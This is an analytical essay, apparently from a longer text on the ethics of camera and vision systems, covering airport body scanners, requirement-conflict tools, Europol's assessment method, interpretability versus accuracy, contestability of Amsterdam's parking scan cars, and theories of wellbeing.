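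Giving up the scale can also leave a designer without a consistent overall ranking. Suppose a designer only ranks three sensors. For safety the order is A, B, C, for privacy B, C, A, and for cost C, A, B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so following the majority doesn't identify a best sensor. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions.

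The defenders' reply seems right when the range of acceptable weights is wide, but much weaker when it is narrow. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes two options as "on a par" when neither is better but they are not equally good either. One sign of parity is that a small improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. If no camera and the stick figure were exactly equal, finding one more fall a year should make the stick figure the better choice, yet many people would still hesitate.

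More calculation won't help in such a case. Somebody has to commit to one option, preferably the person who will live with it, so each resident could decide about her own bathroom. This won't work for a camera over a public square, where one person's choice decides for everyone.

### The airport body scanner

Airport body scanners are a standard example of innovation, and Taebi (2021) uses them in *Values in Design and Responsible Innovation* to compare removing a value conflict through design with balancing the values. The US government rapidly expanded its use of scanners after a man got explosives onto a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. According to Gulf News, both types of scanner at first showed travellers naked. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, defended them by saying that nobody could store the images and that the officer who saw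 them never dealt with the passenger, but that officer still saw passengers naked.

Congress responded with a 2012 law that set a minimum for privacy. Every scanner had to have software that locates suspicious objects automatically, so that officers see a generic figure instead of an image of the passenger. The government later extended the deadline from 1 June 2012 to 1 June 2013, according to TSA's *Rapiscan Backscatter Contract Terminated* (2013). All the millimetre-wave scanners, made by L3, had the software by January 2013. Rapiscan, which made the X-ray scanners, could not produce a version that worked, and on 18 January TSA announced that it had ended the company's contract. Star-Advertiser's *TSA ends contract with producer of body scanners* reported that 174 machines would be removed. TSA had removed them all by May, according to *TSA "Unplugs, Boxes Up, and Ships Back" X-Ray Body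 Scanners* (2013) by EPIC, a privacy group that had sued over the scanners.

Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, concludes that good design can overcome a trade-off that seems insurmountable. But she also notes that, even with the generic figure, passengers had to stand with their legs apart and their hands up, like people surrendering to the police, which she counts as a loss of dignity. A European competitor later offered a scanner that lets people keep their hands down.

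The software also created a new problem because it used different settings for men and women to distinguish hidden objects from parts of the body. TSA's *What are the screening procedures for transgender persons?* explained that it "looks at the anatomy of men and women differently". Officers pressed a blue or a pink button based on each passenger's appearance, and a passenger whose body did not match the button could face additional screening. Officers described this to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *GAO Tells TSA It Needs To Make Sure Its Screening Tech Still Works Well, Isn't Racist*. The new scanners no longer exposed passengers' bodies to an officer's eyes, but an officer might now touch a transgender woman because the software had flagged her body as a possible weapon.

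Civil rights organisations also reported that the scanners regularly raised alarms on coarse hair, religious headwear and prostheses, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2022). The auditors visited four airports and interviewed seven organisations, which is too few to generalise from. They could not check the complaints against records because TSA had not collected data on which passengers it sent for additional screening.

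On 31 March 2022, TSA (2022) announced that it would replace the software with a version that needs no male or female setting. It had received $18.6 million to develop, test and install the update. Until then, starting in May 2022, officers used less invasive checks for passengers who set off the scanner in a sensitive area, as TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* explains. The new software was in place at about 340 airports by June 2023. At about 20 airports where TSA collected data, half as many passengers received a pat-down as in the previous year's assessment, according to GAO.

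Halving the total is a real improvement, but it doesn't show who benefited. Here is an invented example with 100,000 passengers, 1,000 of them transgender:

| | Pat-downs before | After, if everyone benefits equally | After, if only other passengers benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender passengers | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Other passengers | 9,900 | 4,950 | 4,750 |
| Total | 10,300 | 5,150 | 5,150 |

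The case in the last column is unlikely for transgender passengers, since officers can no longer press the wrong button. It is more plausible for people who wear turbans. GAO recommended that TSA assess whether its screening complies with TSA's own rules against discrimination, and still lists that recommendation as open. TSA planned further updates for 2026, and in tests they had reduced alarms again.

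The innovation removed the original conflict, because officers no longer see anyone's body. But it also moved part of the burden from all passengers to a minority, who waited ten years for a remedy. An alarm still leads to a pat-down. According to TSA, as of July 2024 the officer doing the pat-down was of the gender the passenger appeared to be, unless the passenger asked for someone else, so the judgement about gender had moved from the scanner to the search.

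The security benefit was also smaller than it seemed. Spiekermann cites a 2015 news report that the TSA failed to find fake weapons and explosives in 96% of covert tests. If that figure is right, passengers were giving up privacy for very little security.

### Looking for conflicts while writing requirements

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) offers designers a tool for finding such conflicts before they buy the machines. It covers systems in which machines monitor the people around them, for instance with cameras that track workers near robots.

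The tool has two parts. One is a controlled language, a restricted form of English with 87 permitted verbs and a fixed sentence structure. An engineer states any condition or trigger, names the system, chooses a verb, and finishes with a list of everyone whom the monitoring affects or who should join the discussion. In this form, a requirement for the care home might read:

While the resident is in the bathroom, the system shall use a bedroom camera to track the resident's time. The relevant stakeholders are the resident, the carer and the manager.

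The list is probably the most useful feature, because an engineer has to think about who the resident is before the sentence is complete.

The other part is a dashboard that calculates a conflict score. Each stakeholder picks one of 56 values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and writes a sentence explaining the choice. Schwartz placed these values on a two-dimensional map, with compatible values close together and opposed ones far apart. The dashboard measures the straight-line distance between two people's values and rescales it to a score from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (the greatest possible conflict).

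Pfister and colleagues illustrate this with a factory that tracks workers by GPS in dangerous areas. The worker chooses freedom, because he does not want the system to identify him. The manager chooses authority, because she wants to know who was responsible for an accident. The product owner, who wants to keep the workers healthy, chooses a value concerned with protection. As a pair, the worker and the manager score 0.55, in the top quarter of possible scores, while the manager and the product owner score about 0.27. These scores suggest the worker and the manager should talk first.

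Pfister and colleagues note that the score does not measure whether a requirement is ethical. A requirement with a high score may still be acceptable, and people may still disagree about one with a low score. The scores are also imprecise, because the team lacked Schwartz's underlying data and had to measure distances on his map.

The score is also limited because it depends only on the two values chosen. Freedom against authority gives 0.55 whether the system tracks a worker's location or films him in the changing room. If the factory stopped recording names, the worker might be satisfied, but the score would stay the same unless someone picked a different value. Two people who both choose "freedom" get a score of zero, even if one wants to be free of cameras and the other wants to be allowed to install them.

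The dashboard also colours each requirement by the average score of all pairs. If a production manager and a site manager join the worker and the first manager, and both choose authority, three pairs score 0.55 and three score zero, so the average falls to about 0.28. The worker's objection is as strong as before, but it looks half as serious because the average includes more managers.

The team mainly tested whether engineers can express real requirements in the language. Of 84 requirements that the team had not used to develop it, the language captured 66 fully (78.6%) and 15 partly, or about 96% in all. That is a good result, although the language accepts free text in quotation marks, which makes partial success easier. The team also captured 20 requirements for a drone system, 13 of them fully. An AI model had drafted 20 for this test, but reviewers rejected six, and the team wrote replacements.

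Nobody has yet tested whether the score predicts real conflicts. In a survey of 17 researchers and engineers, 16 thought the dashboard was quite or extremely likely to make conflicts easier to detect. They had seen only screenshots and an online version, and several had trouble writing correct sentences in the language. The survey also didn't include people like the worker in the example. A fair test would compare the scores with what workers and managers argue about.

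### Europol's seven steps

Police forces need a way to decide as well as a way to find conflicts. Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025) describes a method from a group of police experts brought together by Europol, the EU's police agency. The group presented it in March 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It has seven steps:

1. Describe the moral problem, including people's first reactions.
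2. Collect the relevant facts and note what is uncertain.
3. List the people affected and their interests, using educated guesses if necessary.
4. Choose the central values, usually three to five.
5. Think of options that express those values.
6. Check whether each option is right, then compare the consequences of those that pass.
7. Summarise the reasoning.

The check in step 6 has four questions. Would this use always be appropriate in similar conditions? Does it serve the people concerned, and not only other goals? Would the public accept it if they knew? Does the force have the skills and resources to take responsibility for it? If any answer is no, the force should reject or change the option. The method therefore combines strategies, with minimums first and informal weighing afterwards.

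Europol's first worked case is video analytics for recorded footage. The software would let officers search for an object, a vehicle or a person by description, such as a missing child in a red coat, without matching faces. Officers now go through hours of video by hand. An officer would review every result, and the case assumes that a data protection assessment has found the software lawful. The central values are public safety, privacy and transparency. The group considered four options, although its summary mentions five:

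| Option | Europol's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep reviewing footage by hand | Does not fit the values, because the software could improve safety |
| 2. Introduce the software without consulting the public, for any enquiry | Perhaps the most effective, but contrary to privacy and transparency |
| 3. Consult the public, then use it for any enquiry | Acceptable, though arguably still contrary to privacy and transparency |
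| 4. Consult the public, then use it only for defined purposes with a senior officer's approval | Chosen, although it may miss chances to help in less serious cases |

Limited use is a sensible choice, but the published reasoning does not fully support it. The supplier gave no information about accuracy, "for commercial reasons", so Europol's answer to the question about skills and resources depends on an unknown error rate. Europol finds public acceptance "difficult to assess", and it answers the question about similar conditions by recommending that the force draw up criteria. It gives a plain yes to only one of the four questions. The supplier's secrecy also conflicts with transparency, one of the case's own values, which Europol says includes officers understanding the technology's limitations.

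The table of consequences is also incomplete. It covers only option 3, listing the risk that the software could lead to live facial recognition, and not option 4, which the group chose. A table for option 4 might have included the case of a child who goes missing at three in the morning, where the search is delayed while officers look for someone senior enough to approve it. It might also have included the likelihood that the list of defined purposes will grow.

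Europol calls the method "discursive rather than decisive", meaning that it should improve discussion but doesn't guarantee an answer. By that standard the case works quite well, because a critic can see which steps are weak. A police force that copied only the conclusion would miss those weaknesses. Europol recommends pressing the supplier for accuracy figures or else trialling the software, and says that a force must be confident of its accuracy before deploying it. A force should probably make such confidence a condition of buying the software.

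### The option not to build

Europol's assessment of the options covers continuing to do the work by hand in one sentence. Europol rejected this option because the software could improve safety. The same reason could be used to reject doing nothing in almost any case, because nearly every security product could improve safety. It would be fairer to compare how officers and the software perform on the same footage.

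Suppose officers need five hours to find a child by hand, while the software takes ten minutes but misses the child three times in ten. If officers search by hand whenever the software finds nothing, the average time falls to 100 minutes, which is a strong argument for buying it. If they stop looking instead, they miss three children in ten whom they would have found by hand. The case for the software therefore depends on its miss rate, which the supplier withheld, and on what officers do when it finds nothing.

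One of Spiekermann's ten principles is to be willing not to invest. Her example is a university that tried out an outside company's AI to score applicants' letters for motivation. The project leader did not know how the company calculated the scores, and found out only that it had trained the system on Twitter posts. As far as Spiekermann knows, the university dropped the idea. She thinks an organisation in this position should either get enough access to check the system or give up the partnership. By that rule, a police force would refuse the video software unless the supplier opened it to inspection, whereas Europol would let the force test it from the outside. Europol's approach is reasonable if the trial is realistic, since a force can measure how many people the software misses without knowing how it works.

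Deciding not to build a system also has costs. If a care home resident lies on a bathroom floor for six hours, the family will usually blame the carers rather than the decision to reject a sensor. The home should therefore assess "no sensor" as it would any other option, and estimate how many falls would not be discovered in time. Organisations should also consider options between full acceptance and refusal. A police force could accept searches for vehicles but refuse searches for people by description, or buy the software for a year and make renewal depend on the results.

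A client can stop more easily if it has written down beforehand what would count as failure. The police force could decide before the trial that it will return the software if it misses more than one person in ten in the test footage. Congress did something similar when it set a deadline for the body scanners, and those that failed to meet it were removed from airports. They were stored until another part of the government had a use for them, so the decision applied only to airports.

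## Transparency or performance as the design goal

The police could refuse software they cannot inspect, or buy it if it does well in a trial. That choice is part of a wider dispute about whether transparency or performance should come first in a vision system. The dispute is confusing because people use "transparency" to mean several things with different drawbacks. Amsterdam's parking checks are a useful case for distinguishing them.

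Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, describe how the parking checks work. A car with cameras drives past parked vehicles, and software reads their number plates and looks them up in a national parking register. If a driver has no permit and does not pay within five minutes of the scan, an inspector examines four photographs to confirm that the software read the plate correctly and to look for special circumstances, such as a driver who is unloading. If the inspector is unsure, a colleague goes by motor scooter to look. Otherwise the owner gets a fine.

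### Openness to four audiences

Transparency is openness about a system to a particular audience, and each audience needs different information:

| Audience | What they need to know | What Amsterdam provides |
|---|---|---|
| The public | That the system exists and what it is for | A public register of algorithms |
| The operator | Whether this result is right | Four photographs of the parked car |
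| The person affected | What happened in their own case and how to object | A website with the photographs, and six weeks to appeal |
| The auditor | Whether the system as a whole is lawful and works | Reviews by a personal data commission, and images that a judge can examine |

Nobody listed in the table has to understand how the software turns pixels into letters. Understanding how a model reached an output is a separate kind of transparency, called interpretability. A driver who sees that the photograph shows someone else's number plate can prove the mistake without it. Similarly, the logs that the AI Act will require record what a system did, not how its model works.

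Interpretability is the only form of transparency that can directly reduce accuracy. To make a model interpretable, an engineer usually has to restrict its form, for instance to a few steps that a person can follow, and the restricted model may fit the data less well. Publishing information about a model does not change its outputs.

Disclosure can still make a system less effective, because people may use the information to evade it. Suppose Amsterdam published the live position of every camera car. Drivers could wait until an app warned them that a car was close, then pay the fee within the five minutes. The software would read plates as accurately as before, but the city would collect much less money. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines this worry about "gaming the system" along with other objections to full transparency, such as the loss of privacy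 when datasets become public.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed. Raising one's credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy. This reply works for the parking rules, because a driver who learns the rules and pays is doing what the city wants. It fails for live positions, which only help drivers see when they can get away with not paying. The city could publish the rules and the error rates, and show the routes only to auditors.

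### What vision researchers reward

Most designers choosing between transparency and performance start with models and datasets from a research field that already favours performance. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's main sections sentence by sentence and noted every quality it presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 of the papers, generalisation in 89 and efficiency in 84. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, and 98 mentioned no possible negative impact.

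Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about which values each paper contained, but the difference between 96 papers and none is too large for their disagreements to matter. The sample is a bigger limitation because it covers machine learning in general and ends before 2020, when one of the conferences started asking authors to discuss broader impacts. A paper about a faster training method may also have no obvious reason to mention justice.

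Scheuerman and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer vision. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), they analysed 114 publications that introduced datasets, sampled from a collection of about 500 vision datasets, and concluded that dataset makers favour efficiency over care, universality over context, and work on models over work on data. As a result, a care home choosing a fall detector can easily find out how accurate the detector is on a standard benchmark, but may have no way to find out whether the people in the training videos agreed to appear.

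The research also feeds into surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues examined more than 19,000 vision papers and more than 23,000 patents for a 2025 article in *Nature*. In a random sample of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia (2025). PTI's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents, study finds* (2025) reports that the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance grew fivefold. The papers often called people "objects", which makes the connection easy to miss. Better "object detection" often means better detection of people, even if the researchers didn't intend it. Extracting data about people isn't always surveillance, though, since a car has to detect pedestrians to avoid them.

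These studies describe what the field rewards but don't settle whether it should reward those things. Someone a camera misidentifies would probably have wanted a more accurate one.

### The case for putting performance first

The best arguments for performance come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, because patients got better. Surgeons, on the other hand, had a plausible explanation for removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it to treat cancer, and trials later showed that smaller operations saved as many lives. In both cases testing was a better guide than explanation. Applied to software, the argument runs:

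1. People want interpretable models as a means to other ends, such as reliability and fairness.
2. Testing a model's outputs can secure those ends even if nobody understands the model.
3. When an interpretable model is less accurate, more people suffer from its mistakes.
4. So a designer should choose the most accurate model that passes the tests.

As Pedeferri (2021) explains in *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means. Krishnan also points out that explaining what caused an output does not justify it. A person asked why they gave an answer would not describe how their neurons fired. Similarly, a list of every multiplication that turned a scan into the word "tumour" would be a complete causal account, but it would not help a patient decide whether to have an operation.

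The claim about testing is easier to attack. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical software is a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or that doctors use it well. Rudin gives an example of the first problem, a neural network that was supposed to read X-rays but had picked up on the word "portable" in the image. Hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word is a good predictor of disease. The network would have scored well on more images from the same hospital. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. A test at another hospital could have exposed it too, but the engineers would still have had to find out why the network failed.

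Putting performance first also requires some transparency, because an auditor needs to see the test results. The supplier in Europol's video case, which kept its accuracy figures secret, would fail this standard too.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Another argument for performance is that people already accept opaque decisions from each other. A police officer who acts on a hunch often cannot say what prompted it, and a reason given afterwards may not be the real one. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues worry that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

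1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

Hill accepts the first step for the sake of argument and rejects the second. Human opacity is fairly stable and much the same from person to person, so we know roughly how people go wrong. AI systems have different data and goals, and they change quickly, so they may go wrong in ways nobody has seen. For example, they may discriminate in new ways, and the plausible reasons they can give afterwards could hide it.

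This is a good reason to treat the two differently, though perhaps not to demand interpretability in particular. If the worry is unfamiliar mistakes, another remedy is to test the system under many more conditions. But tests only find failures that somebody thought to test for or that happen often enough to show up. Because one model can run behind every camera in a country, a failure that tests miss could affect far more people than an officer's strange prejudice, which affects only the people on one beat.

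### The case for putting interpretability first

Rudin's case is about high-stakes decisions and is partly a criticism of the usual compromise, which is to keep the black box and add a second program that explains it. The argument can be put like this:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need to find a model's mistakes and combine its output with facts that it lacks.
2. To do so, they need a faithful account of how the model reached its output.
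3. A separate explanation of a black box is never completely faithful. If it were, it could replace the black box.
4. An interpretable model provides its own faithful account and can usually be just as accurate.
5. So designers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

For images, the separate explanation is often a heat map of the pixels that influenced the output most. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog. The map explaining why the image might show a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute. Both maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

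An explanation can be useful without being completely faithful to how the software works. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and software.

Rudin's evidence about accuracy comes mainly from data with meaningful categories. A commercial program for predicting reoffending uses more than 130 factors, yet three simple rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate. In a project on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

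Interpretability is much harder to define for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin accepts this difficulty and the major gains deep learning brought to computer vision, but maintains that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

### How large the gap is in vision

Two older designs show what an interpretable vision model might look like. One is a prototype network, published in 2019 by Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head to a stored head and the wing to a stored wing, then add up the similarities to get a score for each species. The user can look at every pair. On photographs of 200 bird species, switching from an ordinary network to the prototype version lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with some networks it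 raised accuracy.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then uses only those concepts to predict the species. A user who sees that the model has misjudged the beak shape can correct it and get a new prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested these models in 2020. On the same bird photographs, an ordinary network identified 82.5% of species correctly, compared with 80.1% for a bottleneck model whose two stages were trained together and about 76% for one whose stages were trained separately. The bottleneck models graded arthritis in knee X-rays slightly better than an ordinary network did.

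Designers have since applied prototypes to a wider range of images. *ProtoQuant* (2026) covers general image classification as well as fine distinctions such as bird species. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a November survey of medical imaging, notes that several studies report prototype models that match black boxes on their benchmarks, but with more complicated models and training. So in image classification, the trade-off between transparency and performance is often small and sometimes absent.

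The survey also shows that this success is mostly limited to classification. Of 22 classification studies, 17 explain results by pointing to parts of images or to similar cases. Only 9 of 52 studies of other tasks do so, including none of the 27 on segmentation (tracing the outline of something like a tumour). It is not yet known whether such explanations would reduce accuracy in those tasks. *Deep Prototype Learning* recommends comparing interpretable and ordinary models with the same underlying network and training labels, because a better network can otherwise hide any accuracy lost to interpretability.

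The benchmarks also provide little evidence about face matching. A prototype network could show that two people have similar eyebrows, but an officer who sees both photographs side by side can already check that.

### 99% or 95% in tumour screening

Suppose a hospital has to choose between an opaque detector that is 99% accurate and an interpretable one that is 95% accurate. Each gives the right answer equally often for people with and without a tumour. Of 10,000 people screened, 100 have one:

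| | Opaque, 99% | Interpretable, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 99 | 95 |
| Tumours missed | 1 | 5 |
| Healthy people recalled | 99 | 495 |

The opaque detector makes 100 mistakes and the interpretable one makes 500. If radiologists could use the interpretable detector's reasons to catch its mistakes, they would have to catch 400 of them, without overruling it when it was right, to match the opaque detector's total. This assumes that they catch none of the opaque detector's mistakes.

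User studies suggest that people would catch far fewer than four mistakes in five. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues showed nearly 1,000 people explanations of image classifiers, including prototype networks. The explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions and did little to help them tell which predictions were correct.

Doctors had similar difficulties in a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. A good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heat maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps, though the difference between those two drops could have been due to chance. Explanations may therefore help a little when the model is good, which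 supports the defenders of approximate explanations, but they did not stop the biased model from misleading clinicians. The heat maps explained a black box, a practice Rudin already objects to. Kim's results challenge her position more because they include models that are interpretable by design.

The hospital should therefore probably buy the opaque detector, provided that it is also 99% accurate on the hospital's own machines and patients. Some critics call a preference for interpretability in medicine a "lethal prejudice". But Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems, and that patients only benefit from systems that clinicians use. If doctors followed up 70% of the opaque detector's correct alerts and 90% of the interpretable one's, they would treat about 69 tumours with the first and 86 with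 the second. These follow-up rates are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones in a trial.

Rudin's own proposals would not stop the hospital either. One would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, which is not the case here. A weaker one would make the supplier of a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That seems an excellent requirement for any vision system, because the client would know the size of the accuracy gap before debating whether it justified using a black box.

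### The same choice in police stops

Suppose the police are choosing between two detectors that flag people who may be carrying a knife, judging by how they move. The opaque detector is about 99% accurate and the interpretable one about 95%. If 10 of 10,000 passers-by have a knife, both detectors would flag nearly all ten, but the opaque one would also flag about 100 innocent people and the interpretable one about 500.

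Performance seems to matter even more here, since the better detector would spare 400 people a search. But nobody could be sure it is 99% accurate. A hospital eventually learns about most of the tumours it missed, because the patients fall ill, but the police would have no similar way to learn about the knives the detector missed. A supplier could test the detector on actors with hidden knives, but actors may not move like frightened teenagers.

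The person stopped can also demand a reason, which the patient does not need to do. She can decline a biopsy, and if she accepts, it will show whether the software was right. The police can search a man against his will, but in England and Wales an officer usually needs reasonable grounds for suspicion. If the officer says only that the computer flagged him, he has nothing to dispute. If the detector reports that he kept touching his waistband, he can show the officer his insulin pump. If it reports that he is young and wearing a hood, he or an auditor can object that this is no reason to search anyone.

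Interpretability has a drawback here besides lower accuracy. Once people who carry knives know that the software looks for hands at waistbands, they will keep their hands away from there, which doesn't make them less dangerous. Rudin's reply about credit scores does not resolve this problem.

Neither detector should decide whom to search, because even the better one gives about ten false alerts for every knife it finds. The police could use it to tell an officer where to look, but require that any search be based on something the officer has seen and can state. The officer would then have to give the reasons for the search and could be questioned about them. This works only if officers do not treat the alert itself as the reason, and some had already relied too heavily on matches from the national database.

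The two cases differ mainly in whether anyone can check an output without understanding the model. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, and a photograph can confirm a number plate. Nothing comparable can confirm a prediction that someone is about to commit a crime, so interpretability matters most for software that makes such predictions.

### What the public prefers

In seven studies published in 2022, with 2,475 participants in total, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people valued interpretable AI across many applications, and more so when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But under those same conditions, participants prioritized accuracy when they had to choose between the two.

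Kim's participants, by contrast, tended to favor explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving a car. By that standard, a four-point gap would be too small. However, the two groups answered different questions, and Kim's participants had just spent time looking at explanations, which may have led them to value explanations more. A hospital could cite public opinion in support of either detector.

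The preference may also rest partly on a misunderstanding. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to opaque algorithms but not to opaque judges or doctors because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, some of the demand for interpretability would disappear if people knew more about human judgement, and they might also ask judges for better reasons.

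### Contestability as a third goal

An explanation might help a driver who gets an unfair parking fine, and a more accurate system might have prevented the fine, but neither gives the driver a way to get it cancelled. Contestability is the ability of affected people to dispute a system's outputs or design and get a response. Alfrink and colleagues want it built in throughout a system's life, from development onwards.

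To show what that might involve, they made a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that looks for rubbish in the street. The video shows three things going wrong: people avoid places where they feel watched, the software mistakes someone's belongings for rubbish, and the model becomes outdated, so rubbish piles up where no truck goes. Residents then get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city responds by displaying the car's purpose on its side, discarding personal data before transmission, having a person check each image before collection, and retraining the model regularly.

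The team showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and asked what would stand in the way. Their answers produced 13 obstacles, most of them about people and organisations and not about software:

- Residents may not know enough to object. Some believed that the parking cars recorded people's likenesses, which they did not. Even inside the city, staff had described a score of 0.8 for how well the software's outlines overlapped with the real objects as "80% accuracy".
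- Confident people complain more. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and get better service, so a system that responds to complaints could make the city less fair.
- Rules in software outlive the politicians who chose them. After an election the policy changes, but nobody routinely updates the code.
- Contracts with suppliers typically last three years, and the city may have to wait for the next one to demand changes.
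- Answering people takes staff. One respondent said that the officials who handle freedom of information requests were already two years behind.

The researchers started with five people they had picked and asked them to recommend others. They interviewed no drivers, so the list is a good guide to what officials find difficult. A driver might have put the cost of appealing first, or the feeling of being treated as an offender, which some officials mentioned.

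Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to derive five routes by which objections can change a system. People can appeal against a decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy. The other two routes carry lessons from many appeals back to the developers and the policymakers. Amsterdam was strongest on individual appeals and on participation in development.

Reviewing appeals together matters because most people who get an unfair fine will probably pay it. Suppose a tree hides a parking sign and the cars produce 40 unfair fines there in a month. Ten drivers appeal and win, and the other 30 pay. If the city handles each appeal separately, the same thing happens next month. If someone notices ten successful appeals from one street, the city can cut back the tree and refund the 30 drivers who paid. But nobody will notice the pattern on a street where only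 one driver appeals. To catch these cases, the city could have inspectors recheck a random sample of fines from every district, whether or not anyone has complained.

Contestability does not require an interpretable model or reduce accuracy. Successful appeals also provide a record of false alerts, though not of missed events. An appeal can refund a parking fine, but it comes too late for some harms, such as the half hour Shaun Thompson spent proving who he was.

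Designers can move some of the dispute to an earlier stage. AMS Institute's *Designing the Human-Scale Scan Car*, which came out of an earlier design workshop that Alfrink took part in, proposed letting drivers attach a digital note to their number plate, such as "unloading, back in five minutes". The note would start a countdown visible to enforcement staff. An app would send any fine immediately, with the pictures, while the driver still remembered what had happened. Cameras at number-plate height would show passers-by that they were not aimed at people's faces. The workshop participants recognised a tension between being friendly to people and enforcing the rules strictly enough. Some drivers would certainly claim falsely to be unloading, so the city would need to limit how often anyone could use the note.

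*Reclaiming the human dimension in automated urban enforcement services* (2025), a later study in Amsterdam, draws on participatory workshops to argue that scan cars gain efficiency by leaving out context, discretion and the voices of residents. It proposes redesigns that restore some "human inefficiency", such as conversation at the time of the decision. A warden on foot can see that a driver is helping his mother to her front door, which a photograph of a number plate will not show. But a warden with discretion can also be lenient with people he likes. The city could find out which problem is worse by sending wardens and scan cars down the same streets for a month and having a separate team review the fines they issued and the vehicles they let off.

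## Effects on wellbeing

Sending wardens and scan cars down the same streets would show which of them issues more unfair fines, but not whether the cars improve anyone's life in Amsterdam. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a long disagreement about what it consists of. Designers can't avoid this disagreement, because every questionnaire about wellbeing is based on some view of what wellbeing is.

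### Four accounts and one camera

Suppose a warehouse puts cameras above the aisles where forklifts pass people on foot, and software sounds an alarm when someone is in a forklift's path. One of the workers who fetch goods from the shelves has a limp because a forklift once broke his foot, and he asked for the cameras. But the alarm goes off a dozen times a shift, usually for nothing, and makes him jump. He no longer stops at the end of an aisle to talk to a friend, because standing there sets it off. The firm now thinks the loading bay is safe enough to offer him a better job there, and he hasn't decided whether to take it.

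| Account | What makes a life go well | Is he better off with the cameras? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience (hedonism) | The greatest balance of pleasure over pain | No, unless they spare him an accident |
| Satisfied desires | Getting what one wants | Yes, because he wanted someone to watch the aisles |
| Objective goods | Goods such as friendship, even if one doesn't want them | Probably not, because he sees less of his friend |
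| Capabilities | What one is really able to do and be | Yes, because he could now work in the loading bay |

These answers are provisional. Many desire theorists count only what a person would want if fully informed, and the picker might not want the cameras if he knew managers also used them to time his breaks. Critics call lists of objective goods elitist, and one reply is that friendship benefits a person only if that person also enjoys or wants it.

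The capability approach comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A capability is a real opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lacks the capability because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no transport. Similarly, the care home resident was free to close her shutter but felt unable to. On this account, the loading bay job counts in the cameras' favour even if the picker turns it down.

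A firm that only asks its workers how happy they are has chosen one theory of wellbeing, probably without noticing. Measuring at least one thing that matters under each theory would be safer.

### A camera that nobody discovers

Gerald Foos, who owned a motel near Denver, reportedly spent decades secretly watching his guests' intimate lives, and insisted that this was harmless because they didn't know about it. Boonin (2017), in *What's Wrong?*, disputes the idea behind this defence, that what people don't know can't hurt them. But *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) argues that covert watching isn't wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, although a voyeur who is found out can do grave harm and deserves severe punishment.

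The accounts of wellbeing disagree about whether a ceiling camera in Foos's place harms a guest if no guest ever finds it. On the experience account, her life goes exactly as well as it would have without the camera. On the desire account, it goes worse, because she wanted nobody to see her undress and somebody did. She has also lost the capability to undress unobserved.

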